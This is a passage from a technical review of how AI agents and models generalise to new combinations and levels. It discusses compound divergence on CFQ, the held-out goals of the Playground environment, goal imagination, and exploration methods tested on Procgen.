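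With three verbs and three objects, a researcher can withhold three of the nine goals for testing so that each verb and each object appears in exactly one of them. Each word then appears in a third of the training goals and a third of the test goals.

Split A has a different weakness, which does not show up in either number. In training, the agent hears "grasp" only with "dog" and "grow" only with "cactus", so it has no evidence that the verb and the object have separate meanings. It could treat each sentence as a single label and still perform perfectly in training. The design with three verbs and three objects also avoids this problem, because the agent practises every verb with two objects.

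### Compound divergence and accuracy on CFQ

Keysers and colleagues tested their measure on Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), a dataset they built for the purpose. It contains 239,357 English questions, many about films, and a model has to translate each one into a formal query to Freebase, a database of facts. One example is "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?", where M3 stands for a name.

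A program generated the questions from 443 rules and recorded which rules it used for each. The rules are the atoms, and the ways they feed into one another are the compounds, so the researchers could calculate both divergences for any split of the questions. To build a split with a chosen compound divergence, their algorithm adds questions to the training and test sets one at a time, picking questions that keep both divergences close to their targets. The algorithm makes some choices at random, so it can produce many different splits with the same divergence. The most extreme splits reach a compound divergence of about 0.7 with an atom divergence of 0.02.

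They then trained three kinds of neural network on about 96,000 questions. When they divided the questions at random, all three networks translated more than 97% of the test questions correctly. On the most extreme divisions, average accuracy ranged from 14.9% for the weakest network to 18.9% for the strongest. Across divisions between these extremes, compound divergence accounted for most of the variation in accuracy, with an R² of 0.81 to 0.88 depending on the network. Differences in length between training and test examples, a known source of difficulty, had an R² of only 0.11 to 0.22.

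The most common mistake was to leave out part of the question. In the example above, the best network ignored the word "female". A Playground agent that fetched any dog when asked for a green one would make a similar mistake.

Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues (2020), in *-CFQ*, found that more training data reduces the problem but does not remove it. They trained one of these networks, the Transformer, on up to nearly 900,000 questions. Even with that much data, a modest compound divergence of 0.2 produced about ten times as many errors as a random division. At higher divergences, errors were still falling at the largest training sizes, whereas on random divisions they had levelled off. They kept the network size and number of training steps fixed, so the results do not show what a larger network could do with the same data.

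Later models did much better on the three most extreme divisions. Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, collected the results below and added their own in the last row. T5 is a language model pretrained on text that comes in several sizes.

| Model | Division 1 | Division 2 | Division 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 58.5 | 27.0 | 18.4 | 34.6 |
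| T5-large | 65.1 | 32.3 | 25.4 | 40.9 |
| T5-3B | 65.0 | 41.0 | 42.6 | 49.5 |
| T5-3B, writing an intermediate form of the query | 88.4 | 85.3 | 77.9 | 83.9 |
| LeAR, a network designed to learn grammars | 91.7 | 89.2 | 91.7 | 90.9 |
| Codex, prompted with examples | 94.3 | 95.3 | 95.5 | 95.0 |

In the fourth row, changing the form of the output raised T5-3B's accuracy by 34 points, so a good part of the test's difficulty probably lay in writing the formal query rather than in combining the parts of the question.

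Drozdov and colleagues tested Codex, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 tuned for code, on CFQ without training it on the dataset. They prompted it to break each question into simpler ones. A program then searched a pool of 1,000 training examples, about 1% of the training set, for those that shared parts with the question. Codex answered the simpler questions in order, with each answer added to the prompt for the next. On a sample of 500 questions, this method was 94.4% accurate, compared with 80.8% for a plain prompt containing examples.

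By 2022, the splits on which ordinary networks had failed in 2019 were nearly solved. But Codex had already been trained on a great deal of English and code, so it had learned from far more than the 1,000 examples. Drozdov and colleagues argue that it had not memorised the test questions, since the plain prompt did worse and the simpler questions were new. Their argument is reasonable, but it leaves open how many of the combinations were new to Codex.

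### New combinations of friction and gravity

Environment factors such as friction and gravity can also form new combinations. Kirk and colleagues use the term combinatorial interpolation for levels in which each factor has a value that occurred in training, but the values never occurred together. In their example, either friction or gravity varies from 0.5 to 1 during training while the other stays at 1. A test level with both at 0.5, or with friction at 0.5 and gravity at 0.9, is combinatorial interpolation. A level with friction at 0.2 is extrapolation, because that value is below the training range.

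Kirk and colleagues also describe the region of combinatorial interpolation as the convex hull of the training levels, meaning all the points that lie between training points. This does not quite fit their example, in which the training levels form two sides of a square. The convex hull of those sides is the triangle where friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5, which excludes the point with both at 0.5. Defining the region as all combinations of individually familiar values fits the example better because it covers the whole square.

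Rounding each factor to "normal" or "reduced" lets us compute the divergences for this design. Suppose half the training levels have only friction reduced, half have only gravity reduced, and the test levels have both reduced. The compound divergence is 1, and the atom divergence is about 0.29, because reduced values make up half of the atoms in training and all of them in testing. Like split C, this test mixes a new combination with a change in how often the parts occur.

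The combinations included in the training set also matter. If friction and gravity never vary together in training, the agent has no way to learn that they can, which is another form of split A's weakness. Kirk and colleagues note that generalisation would be easier if the training levels included at least some joint variation.

They also rank kinds of novelty by likely difficulty. A value between familiar values on an ordered scale, such as friction, is probably easiest. New combinations that involve unordered options, such as colour schemes, come next, followed by values beyond the familiar range of an ordered scale. An unordered option that never occurred in training is hardest. Playground's test set includes both new combinations that involve unordered options and unordered options that never occurred in training.

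### Playground's 64 held-out goals

Colas and colleagues sorted the 64 goals that the social partner never describes into five types. The table gives results for agents that did not practise goals of their own invention, so they had no training on any of the 64.

| Type | Goals | Example | What the agent has learned | Zero-shot result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New pairing of colour and object | 4 | grasp red tree | grasping other red things, and trees of other colours | excellent |
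| 2. Object with an unknown name | 8 | grasp red flower | grasping other red things | failure |
| 3. New pairing of verb and category | 4 | grasp any animal | growing animals, and grasping particular ones | excellent |
| 4. New pairing of verb and object | 4 | grasp blue fly | growing flies, and grasping other things | excellent |
| 5. Familiar verb, different rule | 44 | grow any cactus | growing animals, and grasping cacti | middling |

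These counts come from the full list of goals. A passage in the same paper gives 4 goals for type 2 and 48 for type 5, apparently because it groups the four flower-growing goals with those for other plants.

These agents' overall success rate of 0.51 mostly reflects type 5, which accounts for 69% of the goals. An agent that achieved every goal of types 1, 3 and 4, none of type 2 and half of type 5 would score 34 out of 64, or 0.53. The average is therefore consistent with an agent that recombines familiar words almost perfectly but meets special obstacles in types 2 and 5.

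#### A word that never occurs in training

Colas and colleagues state that their test set has "null atom divergence", with every word in it belonging to the training distribution. The word "flower" is an exception, because they removed every goal containing it from training. It is therefore a new atom in the terms of Keysers and colleagues, and the eight flower goals fail the requirement on atom divergence.

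The flower object may be familiar, since the simulator can add a flower to a scene at random, and an agent that picks up a red one is told that it has grasped a red thing. But the agent has never heard the object's name. Karch and colleagues explain that the unknown word also interferes with "red", which might otherwise have let the agent manage "grasp red flower" some of the time by going for anything red. A recurrent network reads the goal one word at a time and compresses the sentence into a list of 100 numbers. An untrained word disturbs the whole list, including the part that would have carried "red".

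The frequencies of the other words do not match either. Going by the word lists, "grow" appears in 49 of the 64 held-out goals but only 46 of the 191 left for training. For the three verbs alone, with every goal counted once, the atom divergence is about 0.16, eight times the limit that Keysers and colleagues set. Agents may therefore find growing plants difficult partly because they have had less practice with "grow" than with "grasp".

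Colas and colleagues could have kept "flower" among the atoms by leaving a few flower goals in training, as they did with flies, which the agent learns to grow but not to grasp. A test with a new word is still legitimate, but it measures how an agent handles an unfamiliar part. In *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents*, Stanić, Tang and colleagues (2022) explicitly test agents on unfamiliar objects in Crafter, a 2D survival game. In their most extreme setting, agents train with one version of each common object, such as trees and cows, and then meet only three differently coloured versions. A separate set of tests changes the number of objects. Neither set withholds combinations of familiar parts, so neither tests compositional generalisation in the sense used here.

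#### Plants that refuse food

An agent cannot learn from growing animals that plants accept only water, so at first it can do no better than bring either food or water. Colas and colleagues conclude that no agent can exceed a success rate of one half on these goals without further training, and their agents did bring food and water to plants equally often.

The limit of one half applies only when the scene contains both food and water. Colas and colleagues describe a social partner that adds only water when the goal is to grow a plant. Food would then be present only by chance, and an agent with only water to bring would succeed.

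Information could also leak in the other direction, because "Grow any red thing" remains a training goal and becomes true when a red plant grows. An agent that happened to water a red plant could in principle learn from the partner's description that watering works. The even split between food and water suggests that few agents learned much this way.

The state vector represents a grown plant much like a grown animal, so the network that detects whether a goal has been achieved could reward the right outcome for plants even though the policy had not learned how to produce it. Success on a new combination can thus depend on separate abilities, here recognising growth and causing it, that do not generalise equally well.

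### Who decides what counts as an atom

One objection to compound divergence is that it measures the designer's description of the world as much as the test's difficulty. "Green dog" is a new combination in Playground because the designers treat "green" and "dog" as separate atoms. If they had given every coloured object its own name, the same test would contain a new atom.

Keysers and colleagues say they designed CFQ's rules to give "few and meaningful atoms", and wanted each rule to behave the same way wherever it applied. Playground's "grow" does not meet that standard, because its effect depends on the kind of object. A designer who followed the standard strictly would split "grow" into two atoms, one for animals and one for plants. The plant atom would never occur in training, so the 44 goals of type 5 would test a new atom. Only the 12 goals of types 1, 3 and 4 in the test set would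 then purely recombine familiar parts.

Sentences written by people make it harder to choose the atoms, because no list of rules generated the sentences. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) takes its atoms from the formal queries paired with the sentences. For a question about rivers, the atoms might be "longest" and "river", and the compound "longest(river)". The paper also relaxes the first requirement, so that each atom must appear at least once in training. A different, equally defensible choice of atoms would produce a different test.

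The choice of atoms is at least explicit, so anyone who disagrees can change the list and recalculate. Compound divergence predicted the accuracy of three different networks on CFQ and on SCAN, an older dataset in which a model translates commands such as "turn left twice and jump" into sequences of actions. An arbitrary list of atoms would be unlikely to predict accuracy this well. But both datasets involve translating text, and a list that works for translation may not work for an agent that has to move around a room and act on objects.

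### When two tests rank models differently

Keysers and colleagues used the same method to construct tests from CFQ and SCAN, but the LSTM and the Transformer ranked in opposite orders on the two. On the most extreme train-test splits of CFQ, the LSTM, the oldest of the three networks, had the lowest accuracy, at 14.9% against 17.9% for the Transformer. On similar splits of SCAN, the LSTM scored 6.1% and the Transformer 1.1%. Both differences are larger than the variation between repeated runs.

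Two divisions of the same dataset can also give conflicting results. In the table above, T5-large and T5-3B are level on division 1, but T5-3B is 17 points ahead on division 3. Whether a larger model generalises better to new combinations depends on which combinations the algorithm held out.

*Compositional Generalization in Dependency Parsing* (2021) looks into the reasons by keeping CFQ's questions but requiring a diagram of each question's grammar instead of a database query. A parser built for this task handled high compound divergence better than the models that write queries, but its accuracy still varied widely between divisions with the same divergence. The paper concludes that something other than compositional generalisation also affects how hard the divisions are, and uses the diagrams to identify the grammatical structures that tend to go with failure.

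These results weaken the idea that compositional generalisation is a single quantity that a model has more or less of. They are a smaller problem for the tests themselves, provided researchers use several divisions and report each result. The networks whose ranking reversed between CFQ and SCAN also all scored below 20% on both, and a ranking of models that all do badly is a poor guide to which will do better on something else.

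A system that does well on one test may do badly on another. Several systems had reached 100% on SCAN by 2020, but Drozdov and colleagues note that good results there often did not carry over to harder datasets. SCAN has 38 rules, compared with CFQ's 443. Playground's goals are simpler still, at most four words long. Tsarkov and colleagues found that Transformers had more trouble with new ways of building sentences than with new words in familiar sentence patterns. The held-out goals in Playground all follow familiar patterns, so good results on types 1, 3 and 4 are evidence of the easier kind of generalisation.

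### Test cases with no answer in the training data

Some held-out cases require knowledge that no agent could have learned in training. Kirk and colleagues give the extreme example of an agent trained from scratch on one level of NetHack and tested on very different levels, where it may meet monsters and items it has never encountered. They argue that there is no reason to expect standard reinforcement learning to succeed there. An agent would need prior knowledge, built-in assumptions about how levels vary, or a chance to adapt during the test.

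The goals about plants are a milder case. One could argue for removing them, since they lower the score for a reason unrelated to how well the agent combines words.

Colas and colleagues had a reason to keep exceptions to learned rules in their tests, since these are a good way to find out whether an agent can correct itself, as long as it isn't expected to succeed at the first attempt. The appropriate upper reference point is then the best score that training could support, with the random floor as the lower one.

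Of the 64 goals, the 12 of types 1, 3 and 4 are fully solvable. The four about grasping flowers are also fully solvable in principle, because an agent that knows the names of all the other objects could work out by elimination what "flower" means. The 48 goals about growing plants, flowers included, count for half each if the scenes offer both food and water. This gives an estimated ceiling of 40 out of 64, or about 0.63.

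The agents' score of 0.51 is better than it first appears because the ceiling was 0.63, and the flower goals account for most of the shortfall. Agents that also practised goals they invented scored 0.76. This is above the ceiling, so the practice must have given them information that the partner's descriptions had not.

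## Separating exploration from generalisation

Playground's agents exceeded the ceiling on the held-out goals by practising goals they had invented. Researchers studying this kind of effect have to separate what an agent learns by exploring from what it can do without having tried it before.

### Exploration during training

Exploration during training determines what the agent can learn from. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) illustrates this with a 5-by-5 grid. In training, the agent always starts in one corner, and the goal is in an adjacent corner, four steps away. The agent earns 2 points for reaching the goal and loses 0.04 for every other step. In testing, it starts in the corner diagonally opposite the goal.

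They compared two ways of exploring. An ε-greedy agent takes the best action it knows most of the time and a random action now and then. A bonus-seeking agent takes the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · √(log t / N(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is its estimate of the return from action a in square s, t is the number of steps so far, N(s, a) is how often it has tried that action in that square, and c is a constant. The square root is large for neglected actions, so the agent keeps going back to them.

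Across 100 runs, both agents learned the best route from the training corner. From the new corner, the bonus-seeking agent reliably found the best route, while the ε-greedy agent did much worse, and its results varied widely between runs. Both agents keep a separate estimate for every square and action, so nothing they learn about one square carries over to another. The bonus-seeking agent did better only because it had already visited the squares it needed.

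An agent can score higher on a new level through practice rather than generalisation. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) call a level reachable if the agent could have come across its starting state during training. More exploration helps on reachable levels because the agent can practise them. They ask whether it also helps on unreachable levels, where such practice is impossible.

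Their example is a cross-shaped world in which the agent starts at the end of one arm and must move to the centre. Each of the four training levels uses a different arm and background colour. An agent that always goes straight to the centre sees each colour in only one arm, so it can learn a rule such as "if the background is red, move left". An agent that also explores the other arms finds that the colour doesn't predict the right move. In their experiment, a standard PPO agent learned all four levels perfectly but failed when the background had a new colour, while an agent with extra exploration coped. Exploration can therefore improve generalisation itself, by breaking coincidental correlations in the training data.

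### Why a visible level can still be partly hidden

An agent can also explore after training, during a test episode. Its network no longer changes, so it learns nothing lasting, but it may find out something about the level it is in. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that this can be useful even when the whole level is already in view.

"Why Generalization in RL is Difficult: Epistemic POMDPs and Implicit Partial Observability" describes a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can peek through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. The robot can learn to read every training zoo's map perfectly, so standard reinforcement learning will teach it to use the map. In a new zoo, it may misread the map. If it reads fewer than 95% of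 new maps correctly, it would do better to peek, even though peeking was the worse strategy in every training zoo.

The map contains all the information the robot needs, but the robot has had too few examples to know how to read it. In effect, the otters' location is hidden. Ghosh and colleagues formalise this with D for the agent's training experience and M for an environment that is consistent with it. Many such environments exist, and P(M | D) says how probable each one is. At the start of each test episode, it is as if someone drew an M from this distribution without telling the agent which. The full state is the pair (M, s), and the agent observes only s. This makes the test a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. They call it the epistemic POMDP because the hidden part comes from the agent's lack of knowledge. If the agent's prior beliefs are right, a policy's expected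 return in this process equals its expected return at test time:

J_epistemic(π) = E[J_M(π) | D]

The best policy for a POMDP usually needs a memory, because what has happened so far in the episode is evidence about M, the environment the agent is in. Without a memory, the best policy is usually partly random. Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the agent guesses which item of clothing a picture shows. The agent loses 1 point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing at the same picture until it is right.

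Suppose there are four possible labels, and the agent rightly gives them probabilities of 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01. With at most 20 guesses, four strategies have these expected costs:

| Strategy | Expected wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always give the likeliest label | 3.8 |
| Guess at random, all labels equally often | 3.0 |
| Guess at random, in proportion to the square root of each probability | 1.5 |
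| Try the labels in order of probability, dropping each one that fails | 0.3 |

A policy that always gives the most likely label is wrong 20 times in a row for 19% of pictures. If a policy gives the right label with probability q on each guess, it makes 1/q − 1 wrong guesses on average. The average of this over the labels is smallest when the policy guesses each label in proportion to the square root of its probability. Standard reinforcement learning instead produces the policy that always gives the most likely label, because one guess is always enough on the training pictures. When Ghosh and colleagues trained DQN on the game, it repeated its wrong guesses. Simple variants that guessed at random after a mistake, or worked by elimination, had the same training score and did better on new pictures.

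Ghosh and colleagues prove that adding the same amount of randomness everywhere can perform arbitrarily badly, because the right amount depends on how unsure the agent is in a particular situation. The agent should go straight to the exit in a maze like those it has practised on, and search only in an unfamiliar one. This helps to explain Keshari's result, from the section on held-out levels, that agents in Miner scored far better when they sampled their actions than when they took the most likely one.

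*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) distinguishes the epistemic POMDP from meta-reinforcement learning, in which the agent faces a different task each time. The epistemic POMDP has one true environment, and the agent's knowledge of it is incomplete. The paper also notes that exploring at test time takes steps that the agent could have used to earn reward.

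### How a Playground agent invents and judges its goals

Colas and colleagues built Playground to study goal imagination, a way of exploring during training. Their agent, IMAGINE, starts with no goals and collects the sentences that the social partner returns. When two sentences differ by one word, as "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion" do, it treats the two words as interchangeable. Once it has also collected "grasp green tree", it can produce "grow green tree", which the partner never says.

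The rule uses only the form of sentences. Once the agent knows all the training goals, the rule generates 136 new sentences. Of these, 56 are held-out goals, 12 are ungrammatical (such as "go bottom top") and 68 are impossible (such as "grow red lamp"). The only held-out goals it cannot generate are the eight that contain the unknown word "flower".

When imagination is on, the agent chooses with equal probability between goals it has heard and goals it has invented. The partner never confirms invented goals, so the agent judges them with a reward network it trained on the partner's sentences. The network checks each object separately and gives a reward if at least one fits the description. To judge "grow red cactus", it has to combine what it learned about growth from animals with what it learned about cacti from grasping them.

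The agent also uses the reward function to learn from old experience about goals it wasn't pursuing at the time. It compares a stored step with up to 40 candidate goals and, about half the time, learns from the step as if it had been pursuing one that was met.

At first the agent brings plants food as often as water. After it begins to pursue invented goals about plants, it gradually brings them more water, because the reward function rewards it only when a plant grows. Colas and colleagues call this behavioural adaptation.

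### Measuring exploration separately from success

A success rate cannot show how much an agent explores, so Colas and colleagues added a second measure, the interesting interaction count. An interaction is interesting if a person watching would think the agent had meant to do it. The count covers the last 600 episodes of training:

I2C = Σᵢ Σₜ δᵢ,ₜ

Here i runs over a set of interactions, t runs over the 600 episodes, and δᵢ,ₜ is 1 if interaction i happened in episode t and 0 otherwise, whether or not the agent was aiming for it. Colas and colleagues calculate the count for three sets: the interactions in the training goals, those in the held-out goals, and an extra set that consists of bringing food or water to furniture or to other supplies, which never achieves anything.

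The count is a flawed measure of exploration because it records how often interactions happen, not how varied they are. An agent that grew the same cactus in every episode would score as well as one that grew every kind of plant in turn. The count also rises with skill, since an agent that has become good at growing plants will grow more of them, which raises its count for the held-out goals whether or not it is trying anything new. Skill affects the extra set less, because even a skilled agent cannot make a lamp grow.

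### What the controls rule out

Colas and colleagues ran ten random seeds for each main condition and measured success over 30 attempts at each goal. With the object-by-object network, imagination raised success from 0.51 to 0.76, a gain very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.00005), whereas the flat network scored about the same with and without imagination (p = 0.66). Both kinds of agent used the same reward function design, so the flat policy had similar rewards available but could not use them. Imagination did not increase the flat agent's interaction counts either.

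They then varied how the agent invents goals. The table compares each variant with agents that invent none.

| Goals the agent invents | Share of held-out goals covered | Success on held-out goals | Interaction count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word swaps | 87.5% | higher | higher for held-out and extra sets |
| Low coverage: half the word swaps | 44% | higher | higher for held-out set, even above all word swaps |
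| Low precision: word swaps plus random sentences | 87.5% | no significant difference | higher for held-out set, lower for training set |
| Oracle: exactly the held-out goals | 100% | higher, level with word swaps | highest for held-out set, no rise for extra set |
| Random strings of words | almost none | no significant difference | lower for training set |

Neither random strings nor random numbers in place of the encoded sentence helped, which rules out an effect of mere noise in training. The comparison with the oracle measures how much the agent loses by wasting effort on impossible goals. Agents that used word swaps did about as well as the oracle, so they lost little by trying to grow lamps.

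Agents in the low-precision variant invented the same 56 held-out goals and twice as many useless ones. They explored the held-out interactions more than agents without imagination did, but their success on held-out goals was not significantly better. On the extra set, by contrast, the oracle agents generalised better without bringing any more food to furniture. Either exploration or success on new goals can therefore improve without the other.

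Another possible explanation for the weaker low-precision result is that the agent practised less on achievable held-out goals. If it picks evenly among its invented goals, it spends about 21% of its episodes on these goals with word swaps alone, and about 13% when the random sentences are added. The experiment could also have missed a modest gain, because with ten seeds per condition and a standard deviation of 10 points, it could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more.

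The low-coverage variant tests whether the agent improves only on the goals it invents. It drops half the word swaps at random, so the agent practises only some of the held-out goals about growing plants. Success was about the same on the practised and unpractised goals, and significantly higher on both than without imagination.

### How much of the gain is practice

Word swaps cover 56 of the 64 held-out goals, so agents with imagination practised most of these goals before being tested on them. Their score of 0.76 therefore does not measure zero-shot generalisation, but the 0.51 scored by agents without imagination does. Colas and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the 0.76 as "n-shot" generalisation, meaning that the policy had further training but no outside supervision.

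The partner also does some of the exploring for the agent. It supplies water whenever the agent picks "grow red cactus", so the scene reflects the rule that the agent has to discover. An agent that practises only grasping a cactus gets a scene with two other random objects, and the chance that at least one of them is water is about 6% if all types are equally likely. Part of the gain may therefore come from better scenes. Testing this would require giving the same scenes to agents without imagination, which none of the conditions does. The state vector also helps the agent because it already separates the objects.

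The low-coverage variant gives the best evidence of generalisation from invented goals, because success also rose on plant goals that the agent had not invented. But these goals were very close to ones it had practised. Each kind of plant appears in four goals (one for each colour and one for "any"), so if the variant drops each goal with a probability of one half, it drops all four for a given plant only about 6% of the time. An agent that never practised "grow green rose" had very likely practised growing another rose. The result shows that learning carries over between colours and wordings, but it does not show whether learning carries over between kinds of plant, such as from cacti and tea to roses.

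Another test separates the agent's own practice from the partner's help. In Colas and colleagues' experiment, the partner describes outcomes only in the first 10% of episodes and then leaves. Agents with imagination still did significantly better on held-out goals than agents without imagination whose partner was always present, though this comparison had only five seeds. Once the reward function has learned enough from the descriptions, the agent can apparently keep practising without the partner.

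The experiment therefore gives good evidence that an agent can use language to set itself useful practice, provided its reward function interprets the new sentences correctly and enough of them are achievable. It gives much less evidence about whether exploring more makes an agent better at tasks it has never tried.

### Changing exploration during training on Procgen

Procgen tests agents on new levels, though it has no list of goals for them to recombine. Researchers can change the exploration method without changing the games, as Jiang and colleagues did with EDE, which directs the agent towards situations where it is uncertain.

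More experience can reduce only some of an agent's uncertainty. In a game with many levels, the same screen can lead to different returns depending on which level it belongs to, and extra play won't remove that spread. EDE therefore trains several copies of the part of the network that predicts returns, each starting from different random weights and training on different batches of data. The agent gets a bonus for exploring where the copies' predictions differ, because more experience should help there, but no bonus where they all predict the same wide spread of returns. EDE also runs many copies of the game in parallel with bonuses of different sizes, so the agent keeps exploring in some of them throughout training.

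On the usual test, with 200 training levels in easy mode, EDE's median score on new levels was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the value-based learner it extends. Its average score matched that of IDAAC, then the best method on Procgen. The ablations suggest that the kind of exploration mattered, since agents that explored wherever their total uncertainty was high did significantly worse on new levels than agents that targeted only the reducible part. Bootstrapped DQN, the only agent to do well on bsuite's test of exploration, scored below plain DQN on Procgen. It was good at finding a distant reward in one fixed world but did not separate reducible from irreducible uncertainty.

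These results do not separate exploration from generalisation as cleanly as the Playground controls do. Better exploration can raise the test score by helping the agent master the training levels, and Jiang and colleagues mention this explanation as well as the more interesting one. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of training, since Keshari audited published code and found that the EDE agent still takes a random action 5% of the time during testing.

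Weltevrede and colleagues studied the limits of exploration in Four Rooms, a MiniGrid task with four connected rooms. They trained agents on 200 levels and tested them on 200 unreachable ones, whose doorways and goal never matched a training level. Agents that explored continuously, using one component of EDE, visited more of the training levels than agents using the researchers' own method, but did worse on the test levels.

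Weltevrede and colleagues suggest that the cause is inaccurate targets. DQN learns the value of a state partly from its own estimate of the next state's value. An exploring agent visits many states only once or twice, so it learns from estimates that are often wrong, and the errors can create false patterns. Their method, Explore-Go, starts every training episode with a random number of exploring steps, discards that experience and treats wherever the agent ends up as a new starting point. The agent then tries to solve the level from there as usual and gets accurate values. The researchers caution that their results do not fully isolate or prove a trade-off between exploring widely and estimating accurately.

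Explore-Go depends on a good explorer. An earlier paper, *Explore-Go* (2024), tested the method on Procgen, where random actions do not take an agent far. The researchers trained a separate agent to seek novelty for up to 200 steps at the start of each episode, but suspected that it did not explore very well.

### Exploring at test time on Procgen

Ghosh and colleagues turned the epistemic POMDP argument into an algorithm called LEEP. It trains four policies, each on its own random sample of the training levels, and penalises each one for departing from a joint policy. For every action, the joint policy takes the highest probability that any of the four gives it, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The joint policy therefore strongly favours an action when all four do, but behaves more randomly when they disagree, because it spreads probability across their different choices.

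LEEP beat PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it on BigFish. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO's score on new levels fell during training until it was below that of the random policy it started from, while LEEP avoided the decline. An ensemble without the penalty for disagreement did better than PPO but not as well as LEEP.

Random actions are an inefficient way to search a maze. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) trained a policy to explore without using the game's own reward. Instead, the reward at each step was higher the more the current image differed from the most similar earlier images in the same episode, so the policy learned to visit as much of the level as possible.

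They found that exploring generalised much better than seeking reward. After training on 200 levels, the gap between training and new levels was:

| Game | Policy trained to explore | Policy trained for the game's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1.7% | 38.8% |
| Jumper | 8.5% | 27.5% |
| Miner | 4.3% | 13.1% |

To check that the small generalisation gaps were not just due to poor exploration, Zisselman and colleagues compared the exploring policy with a hand-designed explorer, which follows the wall in Maze. The policy's training scores were close to optimal. The comparison with the reward-seeking policy is still imperfect because the two were scored on different rewards and only the exploring policy had memory, although the researchers report that adding memory to the reward-seeking policy made it worse.

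Their explanation is that a network can memorise the particular route that the reward favours in each training level, whereas exploring requires much the same behaviour in every level. In a related test, they hid the walls and goal of Maze from an agent with a memory. It succeeded in 85% of its 128 training mazes, presumably by bumping into walls until it recognised the maze. In new mazes, which it could not recognise, it did no better than a random policy.

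Exploration alone doesn't win the game, so the ExpGen method also trains ten policies to seek the game's reward. If enough of them agree on an action, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the exploring policy takes over for a few steps, which may bring the agent to a place where the ten agree again. The number of steps is random, to stop the agent from shuttling between two places.

The scores below are from new levels, averaged over ten runs. IDAAC learns its policy and its value estimates separately and discourages the network from relying on superficial features of the levels.

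| Game | PPO | LEEP | ExpGen with PPO | IDAAC | ExpGen with IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 5.6 | 7.8 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| Plunder | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 23.3 | 23.6 |
| Leaper | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

Exploring at test time helped most in Maze and Heist, where the agent has to search for something. In Heist, ExpGen scored 7.4, far above the 3.15 that Keshari measured for random play under a different test procedure, while PPO scored 2.4, below it. In BigFish and Plunder, ignoring superficial features helped much more than exploring, and adding ExpGen to IDAAC brought no improvement. In Plunder and Leaper, ExpGen with PPO scored lower than PPO alone. LEEP did not beat PPO on Dodgeball here, although Ghosh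 and colleagues reported that it did.

A generalisation gap can have different causes in different games, which a single average over Procgen's 16 games would hide. In Heist, the gap closes when the agent searches, and in Plunder it closes when the network learns better features.

The timing of exploration also mattered. Zisselman and colleagues trained a single policy on a weighted sum of the game's reward and the exploration reward. This policy did better than PPO on Maze but worse than ExpGen, which explores only when its policies disagree. They warn that exploring at test time needs safeguards wherever a wrong action could be disastrous.

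### Teaching an agent to explore

More recent work tests whether an agent can learn to explore from a teacher. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) trained agents to copy people playing Maze and Heist. Some players could see the whole level and went almost straight to the goal. Others could see only their immediate surroundings and had to search, so they averaged 51.6 steps per maze, compared with 28.6 for the players with the full view. The recordings contained the full image in both cases, so the two sets of training data differed only in the players' behaviour.

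Agents that copied either group did about equally well on the 200 training levels. On new levels, those that copied the restricted players kept improving, while those that copied the fully sighted players got slightly worse with more training. The restricted players' games were longer, which gave the agents more steps to learn from. To check whether this explained the difference, Zisselman and colleagues recorded extra Maze games from sighted players until the total number of steps matched, and the agents that copied them still overfitted.

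They also prove an upper bound on how far a copying agent falls short of the best policy. One term in the bound grows with √(I/m), where I is how much information about the particular level influences the player's actions, and m is the number of levels demonstrated. Reducing I to a quarter therefore shrinks this term as much as demonstrating four times as many levels.

Hiding too much from demonstrators can reduce the benefit. In a parallel experiment, people steered a robot arm to fit pegs into holes of various shapes while random noise covered part of their view. The robot learned from their demonstrations on two shapes and then tried two new ones. It succeeded on the new shapes 20% and 17% of the time without noise, and 96% and 79% of the time with moderate noise. With the heaviest noise, the people succeeded in only 58% of attempts, and the robot's success on the new shapes fell to 21%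 and 54%.

Another approach gives the agent a reason to explore on its own. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) investigates when exploration emerges in an agent trained only to maximise reward. The agent stays in the same environment for several episodes, with a 1/n probability after each one that a new environment replaces it. It can therefore use what it finds out in early episodes in later ones. In the zero-shot tests on Procgen, by contrast, exploration has to be useful within a single episode.

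*Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (2026) handles the single-episode case with a teacher that knows the hidden state, such as the agent's true position in a maze when the agent sees only a small part of it. The agent plays up to a random step, and the teacher continues from there. The agent then learns to connect its history, including its wrong turns, with what the teacher did next. Because the history comes from the agent's own play, the agent practises recovering from situations it gets into.

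## Prior knowledge and language-model agents

Playground's agents began with random weights, so everything they knew about plants came from the experiment. The estimated ceiling of 0.63 for their score on the held-out goals assumes that they cannot know in advance that plants need water, not food. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about watering plants, so in the same room it would probably bring water to the cactus at the first attempt. It could beat the ceiling without practising any goals.

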